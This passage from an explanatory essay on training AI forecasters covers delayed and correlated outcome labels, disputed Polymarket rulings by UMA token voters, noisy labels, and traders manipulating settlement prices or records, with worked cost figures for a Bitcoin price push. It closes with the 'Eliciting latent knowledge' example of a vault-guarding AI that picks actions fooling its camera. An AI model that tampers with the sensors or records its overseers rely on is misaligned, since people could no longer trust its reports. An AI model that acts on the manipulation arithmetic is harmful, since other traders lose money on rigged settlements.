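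The correct forecaster has a penalty of 0.25 on every prediction. A "gambler" that always gives heads a 100% chance has a penalty of 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails, or 0.5 on average. If each coin counted once, the gambler would soon fall behind. After 100 coins, it would be ahead only if fewer than 25 had landed tails, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

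But with the repeated predictions, the latest coin always accounts for about nine tenths of the total. After four coins there have been 1,111 predictions, and 1,000 of them were about the fourth coin:

| How the coins landed | Total penalty, 50% forecaster | Total penalty, gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Three tails, then heads | 277.75 | 111 |
| Three heads, then tails | 277.75 | 1,000 |

The gambler leads whenever the latest coin landed heads, even if every earlier coin landed tails. So it is ahead after about half of the coins, however long the game lasts. In the first row its lead is 166.75, or 15% of the number of predictions, and its lead after a head is never a smaller share than that.

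This is a problem for any learner that follows whichever forecaster has done best so far. Researchers usually judge such learners by their regret:

regret = learner's total penalty − total penalty of the best forecaster in the pool

The best forecaster is the one with the lowest total loss in hindsight. Average regret is the learner's total loss minus the best forecaster's, divided by the number of predictions. When feedback is immediate, standard methods bring average regret down to zero over time, so the learner ends up doing about as well as the best forecaster available.

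With the delayed coins, no learner can do this. Suppose the pool also contains a second gambler that always predicts tails. After each coin, one of the two gamblers was right about that coin. On average, that gambler got half of the earlier predictions wrong, but these make up less than a tenth of the total, so its expected penalty per prediction is below 0.05. Because the coins are fair, no learner's expected penalty per prediction can be below 0.25. Expected average regret is therefore above 0.20 after every coin, even for the forecaster that correctly says 50% each time.

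Giving later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts about equally, fixes the problem if the designer knows how fast the repetitions grow. But the same weights fail if the k-th coin comes up for prediction 10^(10^k) times, and Garrabrant and colleagues argue that tailoring the weights to each case amounts to building in the right answer from the start.

### One comparison per coin

Garrabrant and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called EvOp, which compares forecasters two at a time. It finds a prediction on which the two clearly disagree, waits for the outcome, scores both, and only then looks for the next disagreement, ignoring all the predictions in between. They call the resulting sequence of predictions independent because each one comes after feedback on the previous one.

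In the coin example, EvOp uses at most one prediction per coin, so a gambler can no longer gain a thousand times from the same lucky coin. The gambler falls behind the 50% forecaster by an average of 0.25 per coin. EvOp then compares each forecaster with every rival and copies the one whose worst result is best.

If one forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions on some set of questions, and all the outcomes eventually arrive, EvOp's predictions on those questions are guaranteed to converge to that forecaster's. There is no guarantee if the pool contains only good but imperfect forecasters, as any real pool for wars or elections would.

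EvOp can also be extremely slow. Each new comparison has to wait for the previous outcome and then for another disagreement, and these waits get longer if the delays keep growing. After 20 coins, the gambler would still have about a 0.6% chance of being ahead in EvOp's comparison. By then the forecasters would have made 11 billion billion predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their speed bounds weak "is an understatement", and they don't consider EvOp a practical algorithm.

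### A thousand questions about one election

Long-range questions tend to depend on the same few events, though real delays don't grow tenfold each time. Suppose a developer writes a thousand questions about the next ten years, and all of them depend on an election that two parties are equally likely to win. If one party wins, each question has a 70% chance of resolving "yes", and if the other wins, 30%. The correct forecast today is 50% for every question. But when the labels arrive, either about 70% or about 30% of them will be "yes", and a model trained on them will learn to forecast that percentage.

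For estimating the average, a thousand labels like these are worth as much as

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.16) ≈ 6

independent ones, where 0.16 is the correlation between any two outcomes in this example. Ten thousand questions would still be worth only about six. In the earlier comparison with market prices, a model needed 84 independent outcomes to do better than traders who were off by five points, so this dataset would fall far short.

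A developer who took EvOp literally would use one of the thousand questions and wait for the result before using another. That is stricter than necessary, since questions on unrelated subjects can provide independent evidence at the same time. It is more practical to group questions by the event they depend on and give each group limited weight. Grouping is easy for questions about the same match but harder for questions that span ten years, because a war could affect oil prices, elections and chip production.

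### Using events that are already over

The most common way to avoid the wait is to train an older model on events that happened after its knowledge cutoff. Chandak and colleagues did this for their news questions because waiting for events to resolve was too slow. This approach risks leakage, and its questions can't span more time than has passed since the model's cutoff. A ten-year question would need a capable language model whose training text ended in 2016. A developer could train one from scratch on old text, but that would cost far more than adapting an existing model.

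In practice the horizon is often much shorter than the limit. OpenForecaster-8B could receive news published until one month before the resolution date, so its training was often closer to one-month forecasting. On its test questions, the models' accuracy fell gradually from May to August 2025, as Chandak and colleagues had expected for events further in the future. This is only mild evidence about horizons, because the questions differed each month and the articles supplied to the models also became more recent.

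The time between a model's knowledge cutoff and today is also shrinking, and Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if companies start updating their models' knowledge continuously.

### Questions that resolve the next day

Another option is to ask about the near future and wait for the outcome. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained three small open models this way for eight days. At 20:00 each day, their system collected questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas would have a high of 84–85°F. The models had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stored their searches and reasoning, looked up the outcomes at 20:30 the next day, calculated the Brier scores, and used them to update the models.

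Programs generated about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites. The researchers kept 500 of them, balanced the subjects, grouped similar questions and took one from each group, which should leave fewer questions that depend on the same event.

At the end, Han and colleagues tested the original models and all the daily versions on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. This shows that training on live outcomes can work. Leakage can't explain the gains, because the outcomes did not exist when the models answered. But the models were allowed to read prediction markets while searching, so some of the improvement may come from finding and copying other people's forecasts, a possibility Han and colleagues leave open.

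Even a one-day wait was often too short. Over five days of observation, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because a source was late or an event had been postponed. The system discarded these questions, leaving roughly 320 of each day's 500. This wastes data and could bias the training. If a company postpones results it was due to publish tomorrow, a question about them disappears from the data, so the model trains mostly on events that happened on schedule. For their separate benchmark, the researchers waited an extra day before looking up answers, so that more questions would have them.

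### Scoring the reasoning before the event

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* goes further and removes outcomes from training entirely. The researchers note that lucky guesses are a problem and that many questions take weeks or months to resolve, so they had another language model, GLM-5.2, score the reasoning against a rubric.

In each stage, the forecasting model follows one line of research, writes a summary of the evidence and its current probabilities, and discards the raw search results. The next stage continues from the summary. The judge scores each stage on search, evidence, inference, probability and record-keeping. Each heading has three criteria worth 0 to 2 points, and the average gives a reward between 0 and 1. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, brings a reward of −1 instead.

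The reinforcement learning used just 680 questions, after fine-tuning on 1,646. Some came from prediction markets, while others were written by a language model and resolved within three to seven days. The training ignored the answers, but the questions still had to be about the future so that the model couldn't find the outcomes online.

| Model | Brier score, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score, Polymarket (126 questions) |
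|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

These are good results for a 35-billion-parameter model, though the market was still more accurate. The gain varied a lot between the two training algorithms. When the researchers removed the stages and scored each forecast as a whole, PPO barely changed the ForecastBench score and made the model worse on Polymarket. The main comparisons don't include a version trained on outcomes, so they don't show that the rubric is the better reward.

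The evidence that lucky guesses are a serious problem is ambiguous. The researchers checked 150 forecasts on 30 questions and found that those with reasoning errors picked the correct outcome about as often as those without. They take this as a sign that bad reasoning can't be detected from outcomes. But it could also mean that some of the errors have little effect on accuracy, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

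*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* also proves that scoring each stage can reduce noise without changing the average training update, if each stage's score equals the amount by which that stage changed the expected final reward. The paper presents this condition as an ideal and doesn't show that its rubric meets it. Checking that for ten-year forecasts would still require ten-year outcomes.

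### Does short-range skill carry over?

Developers can also train on questions that resolve soon and hope that the skill carries over to distant ones. Paleka and colleagues warn that it may not. A comparison in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) gives some reason for concern. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
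| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model | 48.9 | 57.4 |

Both trained models beat GLM-5.3 on short horizons and lost to it on long ones. This may be because the training mainly taught short-range skills, but GLM-5.3 also differs from the trained models in other ways that could explain the reversal.

For events that are still years away, researchers can at least test whether a model's probabilities fit together. If it gives an event a 40% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening, a trader could buy both bets for 80 cents and be sure of receiving a dollar. Chandak and colleagues applied ten such checks to questions running up to 2028. The main text reports that training improved consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the appendix gives 15% and 4%. The lower figures are more credible because they match the averages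 of the appendix's ten results. On the check in this example, the trained model did worse than the original, by 46% on the first measure.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested consistency on stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and found about the same amount of inconsistency at each horizon (0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077). But the questions were about a stock's return on a single day, not its growth until then. A typical day's return in ten years may look much like one in two years, so the questions barely tested long-range judgment. Consistency is also a weak test, since a model's probabilities can be perfectly consistent and all wrong.

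In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last outcomes became known in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster as the range grew on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

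This is the best evidence here that short-range skill can carry over within a subject, and for steady risks there is a simple reason why it might. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A risk of 1% a year becomes a 63.4% risk over a century. Someone who judges the yearly risk correctly can calculate the long-range forecast from it, as long as the risk stays the same. People often get this calculation wrong by adding the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or by averaging them, which gives 1%.

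The study has serious weaknesses, and Tetlock and colleagues list many of them, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. They also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The results depended heavily on a few events. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had taken place.

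Few older forecasts can fill the gap. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that historical long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. Others can't be checked, for example because nobody collects the relevant statistics any more.

The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament designed it to avoid such problems. In 2022 they asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about dangers to humanity up to 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the answers to 38 questions were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters did not beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

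Overall accuracy depended on the mix of questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four measures of AI progress, while experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters came closer on clean technology. Their median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. More questions about AI might have favoured the experts, and more about hydrogen might have favoured the superforecasters. Who leads in the thought experiment similarly depends on the latest coin.

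The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and how likely they thought long-run catastrophes were, so selecting the most accurate short-range forecasters wouldn't have favoured either the optimists or the pessimists about those risks. This doesn't show that short-range skill fails to carry over to long-range forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet.

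The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. ForecastBench also asks some questions about events up to ten years ahead, so the questions from September 2026 that look furthest ahead will get their labels in 2036.

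## A peace-deal contract whose wording was disputed

Even when an event happens on time, people may disagree about whether it is the one the question asked about. This happened in June 2026 on Polymarket, where traders had bet on whether and when the United States and Iran would sign a peace deal. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) put the trading at more than $345 million. Several teams have trained models on Polymarket questions, so a ruling on such a dispute can become an outcome label.

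### A permanent peace with 60 days to finish it

The money was spread over contracts with different deadlines. The most contested one was on whether the countries would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), the agreement had to state that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise make clear that the peace would last. Temporary ceasefires didn't count. The two governments also had to sign the agreement by the deadline, or both announce unequivocally by then that they had signed it, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*.

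Both governments announced a deal over the weekend of June 13–14, and on Sunday night someone proposed settling the contract as "Yes". The deal was interim and reopened the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days. The memorandum declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.

| Point in dispute | Case for "Yes" | Case for "No" |
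|---|---|---|
| Was the peace permanent? | The memorandum used the word, and so did Pakistan's prime minister in describing the deal. | The countries still had to negotiate a final agreement, including on sanctions and Iran's nuclear program. |
| Was the deal in time? | Donald Trump wrote on June 14 that it was "now complete", and Iran's security council confirmed a final memorandum. | Trump signed only on June 17, and the US had not announced a signature before then. |

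The text supports both readings of "permanent". On timing, the "No" side has the better case if Ynetnews describes the rule correctly, because a deal can be complete without being signed. The contract still settled as "Yes". Ynetnews later reported new attacks by both sides, and a group of losing bettors threatened to sue. The attacks don't prove the ruling wrong, since countries can sign a permanent peace and then break it.

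### How token holders settle a question

Polymarket leaves disputed questions to UMA, a separate system whose voters hold a cryptocurrency of the same name. Its documentation describes these steps:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer is final.
3. A first challenge leads only to a second proposal, so that one person's slip doesn't trigger a vote.
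4. A second challenge sends the question to the token holders, who debate it for a day or two and then vote.

A disputed question takes four to six days in total. UMA's *FAQs* explain that voters cast secret votes one day and reveal them the next. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked, and an answer wins if it gets 65% of all staked tokens. If none does, the question goes to another round.

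UMA has no answer key to check the votes against, so it treats the winning answer as the correct one. Voters who chose another answer, or didn't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake. The winners divide these tokens in proportion to their own stakes. By the formula in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a winner therefore gains, per staked token,

0.001 × (tokens on the losing side or absent) / (tokens on the winning side)

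If 80% of tokens end up on the winning side, winners gain 0.025% and everyone else loses 0.1%. Let m be the chance that "Yes" wins, and suppose the split would be equally lopsided either way. As a percentage of the stake, a voter can then expect

from voting "Yes": 0.025m − 0.1(1 − m)

from voting "No": 0.025(1 − m) − 0.1m

Voting "Yes" pays better whenever m is above one half. Neither line includes the chance that there really was a peace deal. A voter who is sure there was no deal, but thinks "Yes" has a 90% chance of winning, expects to gain 0.0125% by voting "Yes" and to lose 0.0875% by voting "No".

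UMA says that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority". It relies on the truth being the answer that everyone expects everyone else to choose. *SoK* (2025), a review of prediction-market design, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by picking the face they think most others will pick. The method should work well for the winner of a football match, but less well for a memorandum with two plausible readings, because each voter has to guess which reading the others will favour. The outcome label on such a question reflects voters' guesses about each other's votes, so a model trained on it is again learning from people's opinions.

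### Did seven wallets decide it?

Voters may also have bets of their own. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. A voter with $100,000 in staked tokens loses $100 for a wrong vote, a penalty that a $10,000 bet easily outweighs.

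UMA argues that the real deterrent to corrupting a result is that the token's price would collapse before voters could withdraw their stakes. It adds that an attacker would have to buy 65% of all the tokens. But *SoK* found that 13 wallets already held more than 65% of the votes, so an attack might need only an agreement among existing holders.

Ynetnews cites an analysis of the vote by Omer Aganihu, a bettor who lost about $2,300 on the Iran contract. Of 565 voters, seven controlled 50.3% of the votes, and all seven chose "Yes". These figures don't support Ynetnews's conclusion that seven people effectively decided the result, because half the votes could have blocked a ruling but not imposed one. While the vote was still open, The Block reported that more than 99% of the voting power was behind "Yes", so about 98% of the other votes must have gone the same way. The near-unanimity doesn't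 represent 565 independent opinions either, since every voter had a reason to join the side they expected to win.

Traders could keep betting during the dispute. 杨 reported in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that the June 15 contract had attracted about $66 million when the dispute began, and Ynetnews gives a final figure of $177 million. Most of the betting therefore took place after somebody had proposed an answer, when the main uncertainty was how the token holders would vote.

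### A sale disclosed one day late

Earlier in June, token holders had ruled on a contract that asked whether Strategy, a company with a large reserve of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, for about $2.5 million, but did not disclose the sale until June 1, in a regulatory filing. The token holders settled the contract as "No". Trading on it exceeded $60 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026).

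Polymarket had argued for this ruling in a notice to voters. It wrote that neither the company, nor blockchain data, nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale by the deadline, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." There is a reasonable case for such a cutoff. If later disclosures counted, a "No" could never be final, because a document might turn up years afterwards. A cutoff gives the resolver a fixed record, and everybody can see the same evidence.

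On the other hand, the question was when Strategy would sell, not when people would find out. The filing that came a day after the deadline gave the dates of the sale. Allowing a week for evidence to appear would have protected the "No" side almost as well without contradicting what happened.

The two readings can require very different forecasts. Suppose Strategy has a 20% chance of selling in the last week of May, but only one such sale in ten becomes public by the deadline. The chance of a "Yes" label is then only 2%. Training on prices doesn't avoid the problem, because "Yes" was trading at about 12 cents after the filing. A model trained to match that price would have learned to give a 12% chance to a sale the company had already confirmed.

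In both rulings, the voters went by what the public had been told by the deadline. They counted the Iran deal, which was public but unsigned, and rejected the Strategy sale, which had taken place but wasn't public by then. Two cases are too few to show that voters usually rule this way, but if they do, an AI trained on thousands of rulings would learn the pattern.

### How often rulings are disputed

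Disputes affect a small share of questions. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 Polymarket had listed by late October 2025, or 0.4%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) says that people challenge about 1.5% of the answers proposed to UMA.

The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in the first five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. According to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, token votes settled 230 contracts in April, up from 79 six months earlier. Polymarket may have grown just as fast, so these counts don't show that a larger share of its markets is being disputed.

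Some of the largest contracts end in disputes. One with over $200 million in trading was a bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the token holders ruled that this was not a suit. A training set made from the most heavily traded contracts could therefore have a higher share of disputed labels than the overall 0.4%.

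These figures don't measure how many labels are wrong, since a disputed ruling may be correct and errors may go undisputed. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* mentions a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers that Polymarket settled wrongly, apparently because nobody challenged the proposed answer in time. Sometimes none of the available answers fits. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 World Blitz chess title, but the contract allowed only one winner, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes.

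An annulled question produces no label, while a vote by token holders can turn an unclear question into a 1 or a 0 that looks like any other label. Metaculus's annulment rate of about 8% is therefore not as bad as it looks next to 0.4%.

### What wrong labels do to training

Suppose a share e of all labels is wrong, at random. An event with a true chance of q then gets the label "yes" with probability

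q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

A proper scoring rule rewards the answerer for reporting this number instead of q. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the answerer gets the best expected score on an event with a 90% chance by reporting 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

| True chance | Best report, 5% of labels wrong | Best report, 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
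| 1% | 5.9% | 10.8% |

Random errors pull every forecast towards 50%. The effect is worst for rare events. In the last column, a 1% risk of disaster comes out more than ten times too high. The effect should be much smaller on a large market. If half of the disputed 0.4% were settled wrongly and all other labels were right, a 1% event would look like a 1.2% event.

A developer who knows the error rate can also undo the effect. Subtracting 0.1 from 0.82 and dividing by 1 − 2 × 0.1 gives back 0.9. The developer still needs more data. With a 10% error rate and events whose chance is near 50%, the same precision takes about 1.6 times as many questions.

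Rulings that lean one way are harder to correct. In a hypothetical set of peace-deal questions, 20% end with a full agreement, 15% with an interim one and 65% with nothing. The resolver marks every full agreement and 80% of the interim ones as "yes", although the criteria exclude interim agreements. Then 32% of the labels are "yes", and the answerer learns to give an average probability of 32% instead of the correct 20%.

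The answerer can also learn where the resolver is lenient. If the news makes clear that only an interim deal is coming, the correct forecast is 0%. But against the labels, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.8, while a forecast of 80% has a better score of 0.16. In the merger example, the answerer similarly learned to repeat the judges' mistaken belief.

One could defend this as learning what words mean in practice, much as a lawyer learns how courts read contracts. That helps someone betting on Polymarket. But a shipping company that wants to know whether the fighting in the Strait of Hormuz will stop needs the probability of that event, which the labels can't teach the answerer to estimate.

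### Tighter rules, fewer questions or another resolver

Clearer criteria may not prevent such disputes. The Iran contract already excluded temporary agreements, but the negotiators produced a document that was permanent in one clause and provisional in another. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events and asked which would lead to disputes. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports, late confirmation and other developments outside the rules, but the test shows only that these models couldn't spot the risky wording. Still, many disputes concern answers that somebody proposed too early, which careful drafting would not prevent.

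Tighter criteria can also make the question less useful. It is easy to check whether both presidents have signed a document containing the word "permanent" by June 15, but the answer is weak evidence of whether the war will end. The number of air strikes over the following year would be better evidence, though the label would not be available until that year was over.

Developers can instead discard unclear questions. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) tested an AI betting strategy and dropped contracts with underspecified rules, including one that depended on which ranking of AI models the market operator chose to consult. Ideally, developers decide what to discard before they know what happened. If they remove the interim deals from the imaginary peace questions afterwards, 20 full agreements remain among 85 questions, and the answerer learns to give a full agreement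 a 24% chance instead of 20%.

According to the paper, such contracts should disappear as prediction markets mature. That may be true of contracts that leave terms undefined, but events will still produce compromises that the rule writers did not foresee.

A language model with no bet on the outcome can replace the token holders, as the frozen resolver did in *Future-as-Label*. Wen and colleagues had five models rule on 259 disputed events, using only information from before the vote. The best agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases and the worst in 71.4%. These figures measure how well each model predicts the vote, so a model that always agreed would repeat the voters' mistakes.

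Kota tested models on 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi, whose own staff settle its contracts. A vote among three models, weighted by their confidence, was right 83.4% of the time. Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to 76.1%, because some models switched from right answers to wrong ones that others gave confidently. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those, which implies accuracy of about 70% on the rest.

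These were fairly weak models working from a single search. The stronger agents that Bosse and colleagues used made mistakes on about 5% of questions, but they too had consistent tendencies, which running three copies doesn't remove because all three share them. On their own, the three Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, and they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

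Careful human checking would catch more of these errors. Bosse and colleagues report that their expert averaged 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking all 52,183 OpenForesight questions would take about 11,300 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person, so a developer could realistically check only a sample.

All these remedies favour questions that are easy to define. In Kota's test, at least one model disagreed with the others on 24% of the politics questions but only 13% of the sports questions, so keeping only unanimous cases would remove politics questions at nearly twice the rate. Data feeds favour easily defined questions the most. Polymarket uses one to settle its contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall, without any proposal or vote, although traders may still be able to interfere with what the feed measures.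 An AI trained only on questions that pass such filters would get plenty of practice at forecasting prices and match results, but very little at judging whether a war is about to end.

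## Traders who can move the price that settles their bet

A contract that settles on a data feed leaves little room for a dispute over wording like the one the peace deal caused, but a trader may be able to change the number the feed reports. Every five minutes, Polymarket opens a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who holds the contract can also buy or sell Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents strong evidence that some holders do this to make their side win.

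Earlier research on manipulation had been fairly reassuring, but it mostly dealt with people who tried to distort a prediction market's own price. Other traders can make money by correcting that distortion. If a trader instead succeeds in moving the price that settles the bet, anyone who bet against that move loses.

### Bursts in the last ten seconds

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so the researchers, from Stanford and Singapore Management University, could follow 243,155 wallets (accounts) through 16,073 of these contracts. The data run from the contracts' launch on February 12, 2026 to April 8. For trading in Bitcoin itself, they used data from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The contracts settle on a feed from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges, but the Binance price is usually within about 0.025% of the Chainlink price.

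The researchers compared this period with July to October 2025, before Polymarket offered any such contracts. The imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the five minutes, was about 50% larger in this period than in the earlier one. In the 6% of contracts that were still close to even ten seconds before the end, where a small push could decide the result, this late surge was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the price move in these contracts then reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by news about Bitcoin would have lasted.

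Dai and colleagues labelled the tenth of contracts with the largest late bursts, 1,613 in all, as manipulated. This table shows how often the less likely side won when the burst was in its favour:

| Chance traders gave the favourite | Underdog won, normal contracts | Underdog won, late burst in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% |
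| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% |

These figures show that late trading can overturn a result, but they don't show why people traded. A burst of buying after real news would also help the side that was losing. Hedging is another innocent explanation, but it fits the trades poorly. A dealer who has sold many "up" shares might buy Bitcoin as insurance, but there is almost nothing to insure when the contract is nearly decided. The dealers' exposure also built up gradually, while the Bitcoin trades came all at once.

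The study identifies 821 wallets as manipulators. They made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts and roughly broke even on the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The profit figure may partly reflect how the study selected the wallets, because a wallet had to have made at least $2,000 on those contracts to count as a manipulator. Some of the 821 were presumably just lucky, and lucky traders would also break even elsewhere.

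### When a push pays

In the median contract, about 105,000 shares with a face value of $1 each change hands, while people trade $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. The smaller market could still be worth rigging because a trader only has to move the Bitcoin price slightly, for a few seconds.

Suppose a trader holds 10,000 "up" shares, and Bitcoin is just below its starting price with ten seconds left. The shares have a 40% chance of paying out. Buying $1 million of Bitcoin would lift the price by 0.03% and raise that chance to 80%.

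gain from the push = 10,000 × (0.8 − 0.4) × $1 = $4,000

The trader buys while the price is rising, and so pays on average 0.015% above the starting price, or $150 extra. If the price then falls straight back, selling the Bitcoin costs about another $150. Fees of 0.02% on each trade add $400, so the push costs $700 in total and leaves an expected gain of $3,300. The push would break even if the trader held only 1,750 shares. The price the trader paid for the shares doesn't matter, because that money is already spent.

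### A longer contract or an averaged price

Dai and colleagues propose making the contracts longer. In their model, orders arrive one at a time, and a final push changes the result only if the earlier buys and sells nearly cancel out. If each order has a 60% chance of going in the direction of Bitcoin's true value, the chance of an exact balance is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and about 1% after a hundred.

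Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract also supports this. It increased the imbalance in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. But the longer window may not explain the whole difference. If Bitcoin's price moves like a random walk, a window three times as long should still have about 58% as many close finishes (1/√3), a much smaller drop than the fall in the increase in imbalance from 50% to 7%. The fifteen-minute figures also come from an earlier period, when fewer people may have known the trick.

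After Bloomberg reported on the study in July, Polymarket tried a different remedy. Since August 14 it has settled the contracts on the average price over 60 seconds instead of the price at a single instant, so pushing the price during the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much.

To move the average by 0.03% in those ten seconds, the trader in the example would have to raise the price by 0.18%. If that takes six times as much Bitcoin, the losses from buying high and selling low are 36 times as large, or $10,800. Fees bring the total to $13,200, which the $4,000 gain no longer covers. The trader could start buying earlier in the minute, but other people would then have more time to move the price back.

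After the switch, late bursts as large as those in the study's first sample occurred in 6.2% of contracts, down from 10.3%, and no longer clustered in close finishes. Where traders had given the favourite at least a 90% chance, the underdog now won only 2.5% of contracts with a burst in its favour, compared with 2.0% of normal contracts. This comparison is little evidence of traders' motives, because averaging weakens every late price move. The change in clustering is better evidence, because people trading on news or for other ordinary reasons had no cause to stop trading in close finishes. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the whole minute instead.

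### A thermometer and a reporter

The Chainlink feed was accurate in the manipulated contracts. Bitcoin's price really was above the starting level at the decisive moment, although someone had pushed it there. Other people have tried to alter the record instead of the price.

In April 2026, readings from a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which Polymarket used to settle bets on the temperature in Paris, twice jumped suddenly. The first time, it recorded 22°C after an afternoon that had averaged 18°C, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The second jump came nine days later, on April 15. One trader who had bet $119 on unusual warmth that day made a profit of $21,398. No other station in the area recorded the April 15 jump, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), an NPR report.

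France's weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint about tampering. Users of online forums suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but investigators had not confirmed the cause when these reports appeared in late April. If someone did heat the sensor, the bet paid out on a false temperature reading.

A month earlier, gamblers had tried to get a news report changed. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, had written that an Iranian missile hit central Israel, and Polymarket users who had bet against a strike that day stood to lose. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, Fabian describes death threats from people who wanted him to rewrite the story. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that at least one person also offered him a share of the profits. Fabian was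 frightened enough to consider changing the report, but he left it as it was and went to the police.

An outcome label is a record of an event, and people can change the record without changing the event. If the article about the missile had been rewritten, a resolver that relied on it would have entered 0 instead of 1. Even under a proper scoring rule, a model trained on that label would have lost points for correctly expecting a strike.

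### A diamond that exists only on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI for which tampering with the record would be a natural solution. The AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge how good the forecast video looks, and the AI carries out the actions with the best-looking result.

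This works while people can follow what the machinery is doing. But some of the thousands of complicated action sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show an old picture. The AI may choose one of these because the video looks perfect.

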